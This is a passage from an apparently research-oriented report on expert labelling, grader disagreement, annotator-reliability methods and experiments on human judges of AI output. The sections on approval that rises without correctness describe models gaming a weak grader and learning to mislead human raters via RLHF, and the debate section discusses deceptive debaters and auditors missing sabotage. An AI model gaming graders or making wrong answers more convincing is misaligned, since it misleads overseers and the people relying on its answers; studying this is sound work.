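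Asking experts to declare their standards before they grade, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, would strengthen the test. Expert C explained only after grading that she gave low grades for boundaries to any reply without a reminder that it came from an AI. If she had announced this rule in advance, her 332 grades of 2 would have confirmed a prediction. The developer could also ask a colleague to apply Expert C's rule to the same replies. If the colleague's grades matched hers, the disagreement would be about which rule to use, and discussing individual replies at length would waste time.

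Existing studies cover only parts of this experiment. The pathologists repeated their readings but received no new information, and the physicians who graded HealthBench saw conversations with and without missing facts but never graded a case twice. The psychiatrists did not repeat their grades either, so the best evidence that their standards differed is that their grades on boundaries followed a pattern too regular to be random.

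### What agreement cannot show

Disagreement does reveal something about accuracy. When two physicians give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, exactly one of them is right. So if they disagree on a share $d$ of cases, their average accuracy can't be higher than

$$1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

In HealthBench, $d$ was about 22.5%, so the physicians were right at most about 89% of the time on average. An AI grader that was always right would have agreed with them at most 89% of the time too. If a developer required 95% agreement with individual physicians, the grader would have to reproduce some of their mistakes.

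Physicians can agree because they share a mistake, so high agreement does not establish high accuracy. Evidence that they are usually right must come from a source other than their grades, such as patient recoveries or laboratory tests that confirmed a diagnosis.

Discussion can increase agreement without showing that the agreed answer is correct. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes an exercise in which 13 specialist breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland looked for atypia on ten difficult slides. At first they were unanimous on two slides, and kappa was only 0.22. After two meetings, those who voted again were unanimous on four. On another slide, ten of the 13 originally saw atypia, but six of the nine who voted after the meetings said there was none. One of those majorities was wrong, but it is impossible to tell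 which from the votes alone.

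## What happens to a model when its expert labels are changed

A developer whose experts disagree can ask them to discuss the case or explain their answers, give more weight to the experts she trusts, or use a cheaper judge instead. Any of these will change the labels, but better labels don't guarantee a better model. Several groups of researchers have changed the labels and measured the effect on the model.

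A model learns from one set of labels, and the developer tests it against another. Mistakes in the test labels can also lead to a worse model, because developers use test scores to decide which version to keep.

### Adjudicated eye scans

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. Doctors screen for this damage, known as diabetic retinopathy, by grading photographs of the retina on a five-point scale. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues at Google built a model to read these photographs and used the majority decision of several doctors as the correct answer. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, then investigated what a majority decision misses.

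Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently. They then reviewed every photograph on which they had disagreed, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus. This process is a form of *adjudication*. The consensus grade differed from the original majority grade for 113 photographs (6%), and it was more severe for 97 of those. For 22 photographs, the majority had seen no disease but the consensus was moderate disease.

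Individual specialists detected 74% to 82% of the cases that the adjudicated grades classed as moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote detected 88%. These figures may be too high, because the specialists helped to set the adjudicated grades. Three general ophthalmologists who took no part in the adjudication detected 75% to 76% individually and 84% by majority vote. Combining three people's grades made more difference than specialist training.

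A specialist then worked out why the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade in 193 cases:

| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missed a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 |
| Mistook an artefact, such as dust on the lens, for disease, or the reverse | 39 |
| Confused a microaneurysm with a haemorrhage | 30 |
| Misjudged the extent of the damage | 26 |
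| Other | 29 |

Adding more ophthalmologists would have removed only some of these errors. If the three had missed disease independently, their majority would have detected 85% of cases, close to the actual 84%, so a larger panel would probably have caught many of the rest. Each ophthalmologist also wrongly reported moderate or worse disease in 1% to 2.5% of the photographs without it. If those false alarms had been independent, the majority would have raised one or two in 1,600 photographs, but it raised 31. Evidently the same things misled several ophthalmologists at once. One may be dust that looks like a lesion. Another may be the difficulty of telling mild disease from moderate, since 20 of the 31 photographs showed mild disease.

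The discussions also exposed differences in standards. Some specialists had counted fatty deposits as a sign of swelling if they lay within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, but the study's limit was one. The specialists found the official definitions of severity incomplete and agreed on more precise ones. Afterwards, all three said they had been more exacting than doctors usually are in everyday practice. A developer could settle rules like these more cheaply before grading starts. But if the graders discussed individual photographs beforehand, their errors would no longer be independent.

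A consensus can still be wrong, as it may have been when the pathologists described earlier reversed their majority verdict on a slide. The eye specialists had somewhat better grounds for changing their minds, because a specialist who missed a microaneurysm can look again where a colleague points. But Krause and colleagues didn't check the adjudicated grades against a later outcome or another kind of scan.

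They trained their own model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades. They used adjudicated grades only for the final test and for a separate set of 3,737 photographs, on which they compared design choices such as image resolution. Their main measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that the model rates a random photograph with moderate or worse disease above a random one without it.

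| Labels used in the test | 2016 model | 2016 model with sharper images | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The choice of labels affects how much of a model's improvement is attributed to sharper images. Measured against the majority grades, sharper images account for about three-quarters of the total gain, compared with about two-fifths against the adjudicated grades. For detecting even mild disease, the majority grades instead understated the benefit of sharper images. Sharper images hardly helped when measured against those grades, but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. At the original resolution, a microaneurysm could take up one pixel or less. If most of the doctors had also overlooked it, a model that found it would be marked wrong.

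The experiment therefore shows that better test labels lead to better decisions about a model, but not how much the labels improved this model. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with substantial improvements, but the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different architecture, and combined ten networks. To separate these effects, they would have needed to compare it with an otherwise identical model tuned on majority grades. They left the effect of *training* on adjudicated grades to future work.

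### Scores on disputed cases

Adjudication is slow, so many test sets rely on a vote. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects test scores. Suppose three of five radiologists see pneumonia on an X-ray, so the test records pneumonia as the correct answer. A sixth radiologist with similar training has about a 60% chance of agreeing. On a test of 100 such X-rays, her expected score is 60, and her chance of scoring 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000. If nine out of ten radiologists would agree with the recorded answer on each X-ray, her chance of scoring at least 80 is 99%.

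Flipping a coin would score about 50 on the disputed X-rays, so a trained radiologist looks hardly better than chance on them. When a disease is rare, most of a radiologist's positive readings can also count as wrong. If the majority finds a disease on 1% of X-rays, and a radiologist agrees with the majority 90% of the time both when it finds the disease and when it doesn't, only about 8% of her positive readings will count as correct.

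Elangovan and colleagues tested their account on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when they split three to two. In spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed findings and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.98 on the unanimous X-rays and 0.72 on the most disputed. Four AI models scored about 0.76 on both, so they were far worse than the radiologists on the unanimous X-rays and appeared slightly better on the most disputed. A single average over all the X-rays would have hidden this, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement. They also cite work in dermatology by Stutz and colleagues, who found that ignoring uncertainty in the labels makes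 models look better than they are.

The test measures only whether radiologists agree with a majority vote, so they may still be skilled at reading difficult X-rays. If a later scan established who was right, they might do much better than chance. A model that learned to predict the majority vote could also score well above 60% on disputed X-rays, and well above any individual radiologist, without diagnosing the patients more accurately than the majority did.

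Disputed cases may also contain wrong labels. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that AI models consistently misclassified. Dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis had a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary images but only 0.08 on these, and their agreement with one another was also lower, at 0.275 compared with 0.456. The paper concludes that the images are intrinsically difficult, which is probably true of many of them. But in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to flag suspect images in six dermatology test sets. Several dermatologists then confirmed problems that earlier checks had missed, including label errors. When doctors and models both disagree with a label, the developer should check it before concluding that the case is hard.

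She can do this more easily if she has kept each expert's answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists, which meant leaving one dermatologist out of the consensus at a time. All three dermatologists had considered 318 cases gradable, but the researchers had to reconstruct each dermatologist's list of diagnoses from the public data, which left only 78 cases. These were not typical, because the dermatologists had been less confident about them and had offered a wider range of diagnoses.

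### Labels that come with reasons

A developer can also ask experts to explain their labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of online mathematics lessons. Two education experts had spent six months writing a codebook, a set of instructions for sorting each thing a tutor says into one of 29 types of teaching move or none. A codebook is meant to let other people, or AI models, label far more material than the experts could.

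The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had six AI models label 6,595 remarks with it. They then used the remarks the models disagreed on to get the experts' help in three ways. In the first, the experts checked an AI model's proposed changes to the codebook. In the second, they answered an AI model's questions about the categories. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, and a model rewrote the codebook to fit. Finally, the six models used each codebook to label 4,032 new remarks, and the researchers compared the models' labels with labels the experts had agreed on.

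| Codebook | Accuracy of AI labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by AI alone | 53.1% | none |
| AI changes checked by experts | 52.0% to 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions | 55.2% to 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | about 300 hours |

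These figures measure how well AI models label transcripts. He and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so the gain of 7.1 percentage points over the experts' own codebook may not carry over to training.

The comparison of hours also exaggerates the savings. The experts estimated the 300 hours afterwards, and the figure covers the whole project, including the labelling that produced the test answers. They gave their reasons only after finishing those six months of work, so they had that experience to draw on during the 2.8 hours. Both experts tried the three methods in the same order, with labels and reasons last, which gave that method the benefit of any practice. And once the experts had agreed on a label, they never revised it, even if the codebook later changed. Their final codebook may therefore have scored lower because some of its rules were newer than the labels.

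The experiment also never had experts label the disputed remarks without giving reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons added. They plausibly helped, just as questions about particular babies helped the neonatal nurses described earlier put their knowledge into words.

Checking an AI model's draft was the least productive use of the experts' time. In the ClinAlign project, physicians' corrections to AI-drafted rubrics also added little to the trained model's score. An expert may see nothing wrong with a reasonable draft, and missing rules aren't easy to notice.

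Experts can also explain their reasons to one another. He and colleagues cite MicroTalk, a 2016 crowdsourcing system that improved accuracy by having workers argue over contested items. Those workers were not professionals. Arguments can also favour whoever is most persuasive, so a developer should keep the answers people gave before the argument.

### Deciding whose labels to trust

When experts can't meet or explain their judgements, a developer can try to work out from the labels alone who is reliable. Huang and colleagues did this for comparisons between chatbot replies, using Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each person's error rates from how people disagree. They used 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of whom were experts in the subject. Participants also recorded their confidence, so the researchers could compare their method with simply dropping the least confident judgements.

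They trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on each version of the data with direct preference optimisation. The figures are the percentage of contests the trained model won against older versions of GPT-4 on two automated benchmarks:

| Treatment of the comparisons | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident judgements removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
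| Disputed pairs count less, but everyone is equally reliable | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated reliability decides the winner | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both reliability and dispute weighting | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Removing the least confident judgements produced about half of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard, but only a fifth on AlpacaEval 2. Most of the full method's gain came from estimating reliability. Reducing the weight of disputed pairs helped only when the researchers also estimated reliability.

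Part of the gain may have come from discarding close calls. The method dropped 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. The results also varied between models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model, its win rate on Arena-Hard fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The benchmarks used automatic evaluators, so a higher win rate means that the evaluator rated the replies higher, and the replies may or may not have been more accurate.

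It is also unclear how far the method depends on identifying reliable people. A second dataset did not record who had made each judgement, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgements as one person. "Annotator 1" could therefore be many different people, but the trained models still improved on most measures. The researchers found consistent differences between the positions, which might explain the improvement. Or the method may help mainly by removing doubtful comparisons, whoever made them.

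REALM, the method by Ghiasvand and colleagues, scores people by how well their labels fit the model's predictions as it trains. It can therefore work when each item has only one label, unlike a majority vote or Dawid and Skene's method.

REALM's largest gains on labels from real people were on those from crowd workers. On Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, a model trained on one label per comment was 84.7% accurate, and REALM raised this to 92.4%. But the researchers had selected the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate of 4,048 workers. When each comment had several labels, a majority vote reached 84.9%, Dawid and Skene's older method 91.6% and REALM 93.5%, so the older method achieved most of the improvement. On Reddit comments that trained raters had labelled for emotion, REALM barely changed accuracy (by between −0.2 and +0.4 percentage points). A panel of physicians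 who have all passed the same examinations may be more like those raters than like the crowd workers.

The most dramatic results came from tests with simulated annotators. In one test with two possible answers to each question, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model with 26% accuracy, and REALM produced one with 76%, close to the 78% from training on correct answers. But being wrong 90% of the time on such questions means reliably giving the opposite of the correct answer, which real experts seldom do.

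That test also suggests how REALM identifies the accurate annotator. The two bad annotators supplied most of the labels and would nearly always have agreed with each other, so judging by the labels alone, they would have seemed more reliable. The language model probably relied on the accurate annotator because it already had some knowledge of the right answers. That would be a drawback when a developer needs experts because the model is wrong.

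### When a cheaper judge replaces the expert

A researcher could measure the value of professional judgement by training identical models on labels from professionals, lay people and an AI system, then testing them against answers from none of the three. Huang and colleagues had data from both experts and other annotators, but they trained on all the comparisons together, so we can't tell from their results whether the experts' comparisons were more useful. Krause and colleagues could not afford to have ophthalmologists relabel every photograph, so they also used grades from a screening programme. They trained the model to predict the two sources' grades separately, so it could learn from the cheaper grades without treating them as equivalent to an ophthalmologist's.

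For rubrics, the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues described earlier comes closest to such a comparison. An AI model's rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model was given a reference answer, but less well when it wasn't. An expert's knowledge may therefore be more valuable in the reference answer than in the wording of the rubric.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared a strong judge with a weak one. A language model stood in for the human expert throughout. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert while a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert while Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI safety research.

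Training directly on the expert model's scores raised the stories by 39 points out of 100 and the research plans by 18 points, but it took on the order of 100,000 graded samples. No human expert could supply that many. Ye and Benton therefore had the small model grade its own kind of work and looked for ways to make it a better grader with less help from the expert. They report how much of the full gain each method achieved:

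| Who graded during training | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert model | 100% | 100% |
| Small model, given the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Small model, given rubrics that the expert model wrote | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small model, trained on the expert's written critiques | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

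The weak judge produced a gain of only about 3 of the possible 39 points for stories, but about 7 of the 18 for research plans, where the small model was already more capable. On research plans, rubrics did no better than giving the small model the expert's instructions. However, the comparison favours the strong judge because its scores were also used to measure success. If Opus 4.1 overrated elaborate metaphors, a model that learned to write them would count as improved.

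The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained the small grader to predict only the expert's score, using as much data as had produced the full gain with critiques, training went wrong within 200 steps of every update. Training the grader on the critiques without the scores worked about as well as using both. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the ending was weak or the dialogue dull, so a grader trained only on scores may associate them with the wrong features.

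This is better evidence for collecting reasons than the tutoring study, because it involved training and compared otherwise similar methods with and without explanations. But the expert model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a score, so the small grader could learn from the reasoning that led to the score. Human explanations may be less faithful to how the expert actually decided, which could be why the computing experts' descriptions of their criteria mostly failed to help a model predict their scores. Critiques also take time to write. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert samples for the stories, and a physician who spent ten minutes critiquing each one would need 500 hours.

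Ye and Benton also tried choosing which stories to send to the expert, such as those on which the small grader was most uncertain or differed most from the expert, but this did no better than choosing at random. In the study by He and colleagues, experts focused on remarks on which the AI models disagreed, but the study didn't test whether random remarks would have worked as well. Developers shouldn't assume that expert labels on the hardest cases improve a model the most.

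### Approval that rises without correctness

When Ye and Benton trained a model against the weak grader, the expert's scores rose at first. Within a few hundred steps, they began to fall while the weak grader's scores kept rising. In later rounds of the experiment with rubrics, the weak grader gave the stories nearly full marks, although the expert saw no further improvement.

Ye and Benton give an approximation that helps to explain this. After a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

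$$\Delta J \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}[R \times A]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $R$ is the expert's score for a reply, and $A$ is how far the weak grader rates that reply above its average for the same question. Suppose the expert gives two stories 80 and 60. If the weak grader rates the better story one point above its average and the worse one a point below, the mean of $R \times A$ is (80 − 60)/2 = 10, and training helps. If it prefers the worse story, the mean is −10, and training does harm.

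Training probably makes the improvements that both graders recognise first and then favours whatever the weak grader misjudges, as in the earlier example about the length of replies. Ye and Benton found that the graders agreed less as training went on, and that rewriting the weak grader's instructions afterwards did not generally restore agreement to its original level. They also found the damage to the model hard to reverse, so they had the expert check 100 samples every 50 steps. In the experiments with rubrics and examples, these checks and the choice between graders used most of the expert's samples.

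The expert herself can be deceived in the same way. Ye and Benton cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Wen and colleagues presented in 2025, among the evidence that training on human preferences eventually goes too far. "RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's choices described at the beginning. Simple arithmetic shows how approval could rise although the answers are no more often correct. In this invented example, physicians approve or reject a model's answers about medicine doses before and after training:

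| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers that physicians approve | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that physicians approve | 30% | 60% |
| All answers that physicians approve | 60% | 75% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 75% | 60% |

Approval rises by 15 percentage points, although the model's answers about doses are no more accurate. The model has learned to make wrong answers more convincing, perhaps by adding a plausible calculation. The physicians' approval has also become less informative, since 40% of the answers they approve are now wrong, up from 25%.

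Fresh critiques, Ye and Benton's remedy, can make a weak grader agree with the expert again, but they can't correct a mistake that the expert also makes. If she approves a wrong dose and explains why it looks right, the grader will learn both the mistake and her explanation.

To detect the problem, the developer needs questions whose answers she knows from another source, such as a dosing table. She can have the current model answer them, ask physicians to approve or reject the answers as usual, and track how many wrong answers they approve. Reusing a fixed set of planted mistakes would not work as well, because those mistakes would not become more convincing during training.

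## How social scientists design experiments on human judgement

Tracking how many wrong doses physicians approve is an experiment on people, even though its purpose is to improve a model. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues for such experiments. If a model learns from people's answers, its developer needs to know how good those answers are, and she can't find that out by improving her algorithms. The quality of the answers depends on how people reason, what they know and even how she words the question. For example, adding the word "morally" to a question about how wrong an action is can change people's answers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the paper.

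Most AI safety researchers worked on machine learning, which Irving and Askell considered insufficient background for this work. An engineer who can compare two training methods on identical data may not think to check whether participants improved with practice or guessed what the experimenter hoped to find. OpenAI planned to hire social scientists full time, and several of its researchers helped organise a workshop on the subject at Stanford.

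### People in place of AI debaters

Some questions are too hard for any one person to judge. Deciding whether an injury was malpractice, for example, may require both a doctor's knowledge of medicine and a lawyer's knowledge of law. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that help people judge questions they could not judge reliably on their own. Irving and Askell focused on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner.

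"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems argue before a human judge about where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport herself. The systems learn only to win, so the method depends on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

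AI systems could not hold such a debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. The experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a particular task and judge. It needs skilled liars, because honesty will win against clumsy ones and researchers would learn little from that about an AI system trained at length to win.

Irving and Askell suspected that the outcome of debate would depend sharply on the judge. Debate should improve the judgements of someone who gives up a bias once a debater points it out. But if a judge likes to hear her bias confirmed, the debater who confirms it will win, and training will reinforce that behaviour. Debate may therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. They called this only an intuition, since the threshold might vary from question to question. An experimenter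 who looked only at the average could miss the effect, because if half the judges gained ten percentage points from debate and half lost ten, the average would not change. To detect it, she would first have to measure each judge's ability on separate questions.

The forecasting research described earlier suggested a way to get above the threshold. Brief training had improved people's forecasts for a year or more, and the best forecasters did better still in teams. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. Researchers can identify superjudges only by testing them on questions with known answers, but developers want them for questions whose answers aren't known, so the ability has to carry over from one subject to another. Skill at weighing arguments might carry over, although knowledge often doesn't.

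### Finding a suitable question

The question for a debate experiment has to meet several requirements, which Irving and Askell set out in detail. These are the main ones:

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | They cannot tell whether the right debater won |
| A false answer is plausible | Honesty wins easily, however poor the judge |
| The debaters know more than the judge | She could answer the question without them |
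| The full argument is too long for the debate | One debater can write out a complete proof, so the exchange tests nothing |
| The judge can check some facts | She has to choose between two unsupported claims |
| Liars do not give themselves away | Honesty wins for reasons that would not apply to an AI system |

It is hard to meet all of these requirements at once. Irving and Askell tried a game in which two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge could not. One debater told the truth and the other lied. At the end, each could show the judge a single pixel, the only evidence that nobody could fake. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But the judge could also identify the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This is because people are slow at making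 things up, which might not be true of an AI system.

Debates between experts are more realistic. In an informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether two classes of computing problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. To avoid tells, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from the layperson who was judging, then showed it to other lay judges. Even the layperson who had been present picked the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question, but the precaution against tells had removed the chance to reveal the misunderstanding, so the honest debater never noticed or corrected it.

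In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers could solve a standard problem in logic, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout. This time every judge identified the honest debater. The judge's questions probably helped, but the topic had also changed, and Irving and Askell did not offer the transcript as data. A proper test would run debates on the same topics with and without a judge's questions, and randomly assign judges to the two versions.

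### Research on human supervision since 2019

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has taken up these questions and added others. It leads a funding coalition whose research agenda, The Alignment Project's *Cognitive Science*, covers ordinary grading as well as debate. The agenda includes questions about whether developers should give confident raters more weight, whether raters should talk before they grade, and whether people ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it uncritically. Another question is whether giving raters more time to reflect justifies collecting fewer grades. In theory, people should decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly, because extra thought changes little in either.

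The agenda's questions about systematic error assume that every output has a quality someone could in principle know. This assumption suits a tax calculation better than a reply to a suicidal person, because careful psychiatrists may disagree about what the reply should say.

The Alignment Project also wants researchers to test oversight methods with people where AI systems cannot yet carry them out. One candidate is cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020 after finding that debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Michael and colleagues left cross-examination out of their 2023 experiment with human debaters, so the Alignment Project calls for someone to test it again. Attention is another problem, because a person who audits an AI system for rare sabotage will mostly see harmless work and may have stopped looking closely by the time something serious appears.

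In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) identify five bottlenecks in human supervision. The examples in the table do not come from their paper.

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A physician overrates a reply because the one before it was dreadful |
| Plural and contested values | One psychiatrist puts safety first and another puts keeping the patient engaged first |
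| Limited attention and throughput | A physician misses a wrong dose in her hundredth reply of the day |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | She cannot tell what the parent would have done after reading a different reply |
| Expertise-limited verification | She cannot check an answer about a disease she has never treated |

Fatigue and context effects need different kinds of experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's steps stop paying close attention. A researcher who tests fresh participants for 20 minutes would not see it. To test for context effects, she could show participants the same reply after a good one and after a bad one.

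In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), Voudouris and colleagues ask what human feedback measures. Psychologists have known for decades that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and that people often stop searching once they find something good enough. Researchers have rarely applied this work to grading open-ended prose. One recent attempt is *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a study of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they are defending an option they did not choose. Its 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and justified their choices. The left-right order of each pair was random so that a habit of clicking on the left would not favour either response.

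The field has begun to receive funding, though it is hard to say how much of it pays for experiments on human judges. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, £27 million in total funding and grants in fields that include cognitive science. It describes three of the projects, on a safer design for AI systems, the economics of incentives and the mathematics of training, none of which is an experiment on human judgement. AISI promised another round for the summer, but The Alignment Project later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

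Some experiments have recruited the general public through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. This is fast and cheap, but researchers learn little from it about how professionals judge. Other experiments have used people with relevant training. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tested whether an AI grader judged research as such people did. Twenty people who held or were working towards doctorates produced 117 rankings of AI systems' attempts to reproduce published findings, and gave reasons for each ranking.

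### Do accountants judge tax answers better with a checklist?

Suppose a developer pays accountants to mark a model's answers to tax questions as correct or incorrect. She wonders whether they would mark more accurately with a one-page checklist for confirming the tax year, finding the rule the answer relies on and redoing the arithmetic.

She first collects questions that legislation or a final court ruling has settled, and changes the details so that nobody can look up the case. Two tax specialists write the answer key, which she withholds from the participants. Then the model answers the questions, because the wrong answers in the experiment should be mistakes that it really made. If she invented them, she might unintentionally choose the kind that her checklist catches.

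The share of wrong answers matters too. If half of them are wrong, the accountants will make plenty of both possible mistakes, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. But a good model may be wrong only a tenth of the time in ordinary use. In this invented example, the checklist simply makes accountants more suspicious:

| | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that accountants accept | 90% | 80% |
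| Wrong answers that accountants reject | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy when half the answers are wrong | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy when a tenth are wrong | 87% | 80% |

The checklist raises accuracy by five percentage points in the experiment but would lower it by seven in ordinary use. The developer might still want it, since a missed error can cost a taxpayer far more than a false alarm does. To decide, the developer has to report the first two rows separately.

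**Random assignment.** If accountants could choose whether to use the checklist, the careful ones might choose it, and they would have done better anyway. So the developer decides at random who uses it. She assigns it by accountant rather than by question, because someone who has used the checklist on one question may remember it on the next. She can also have everyone judge a few questions without it first, to measure how accurate they already were. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly recorded what judges believed before each debate, since some might already have known the answer.

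Nobody should know which group an accountant is in until she has finished the unaided questions, or the organisers might steer promising people towards the checklist. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that does this, in which 50 students review manuscripts. Each student will submit a first review before the researchers reveal whether the student goes on to human review or AI feedback.

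Both groups of accountants need the same time limit, and the treatment of unfinished work can affect the result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants reviewed requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond, either with or without an AI assistant. They had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they hadn't reached as satisfied. With this rule, an assistant could change people's accuracy just by making them faster. The developer would do better to record unfinished questions as unfinished.

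**Hidden repeats.** Each accountant judges 20 different questions, two of which reappear later with the names changed, so that the developer can measure occasion noise. But greater consistency would not prove that the checklist works. If the checklist omits the taxpayer's place of residence, accountants who follow it may make the same mistake both times.

**Blinding.** An accountant will know that she has a checklist, but she need not know that another group has none, or what the developer expects. In the default-judgment experiment, the two groups worked in separate rooms, and neither knew about the other's conditions. Whoever assesses the accountants' written reasons should not know which group wrote them, so an assistant first deletes any mention of the checklist. The analyst can work with groups labelled X and Y until the analysis is complete.

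**Preregistration.** Before collecting data, the developer publishes her main measure, her sample size, her rules for excluding people and her planned analysis. Otherwise she could try several measures and report only the one that showed an effect. If the checklist had no effect on five unrelated measures and she tested each at the usual 5% level, she would have a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result.

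Plans often change, and preregistration lets readers see how. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment planned for 20 people and then 380 more. The researchers had said they would exclude anyone who failed a comprehension check but had not specified the check, and they later dropped a planned comparison between human and AI judges. The paper lists both changes.

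Attention checks can exclude many participants. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) recruited 493 people and excluded 66 for failing one attention check and 52 for failing another, even after the researchers relaxed the first because participants said a slider had slipped. If the checklist bored careless accountants into failing such a check, excluding them would leave the checklist group unusually diligent and make the checklist look better than it is. The developer can avoid this by giving the check before she assigns anyone to a group.

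### How many accountants?

Suppose accountants are right 75% of the time unaided, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 80%. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If all the judgements were independent, the number she needed in each group would be

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.8416\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

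where $p_1$ is 0.75, $p_2$ is 0.80 and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The result is about 1,094.

But judgements by the same accountant are not independent, because some accountants are better than others. The earlier formula for correlated judges applies here too. If the correlation is $\rho$ and each accountant makes $m$ judgements, the developer has to multiply the total by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so she needs about 2,133 judgements in each group, from 107 accountants.

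| Questions per accountant | Judgements per group | Accountants per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,094 | 1,094 |
| 10 | 1,586 | 159 |
| 20 | 2,133 | 107 |
| 40 | 3,227 | 81 |
| 100 | 6,509 | 66 |

Longer sessions at first reduce the number of accountants the developer has to recruit, but she would need at least 55 per group however many questions each one answered. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, so she should estimate it in a pilot. If it were 0.10, she would need 159 accountants per group at 20 questions each.

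The questions need variety as well. If everyone judged the same 20, the experiment would show only whether the checklist helps with those 20. She should draw each accountant's questions at random from a few hundred.

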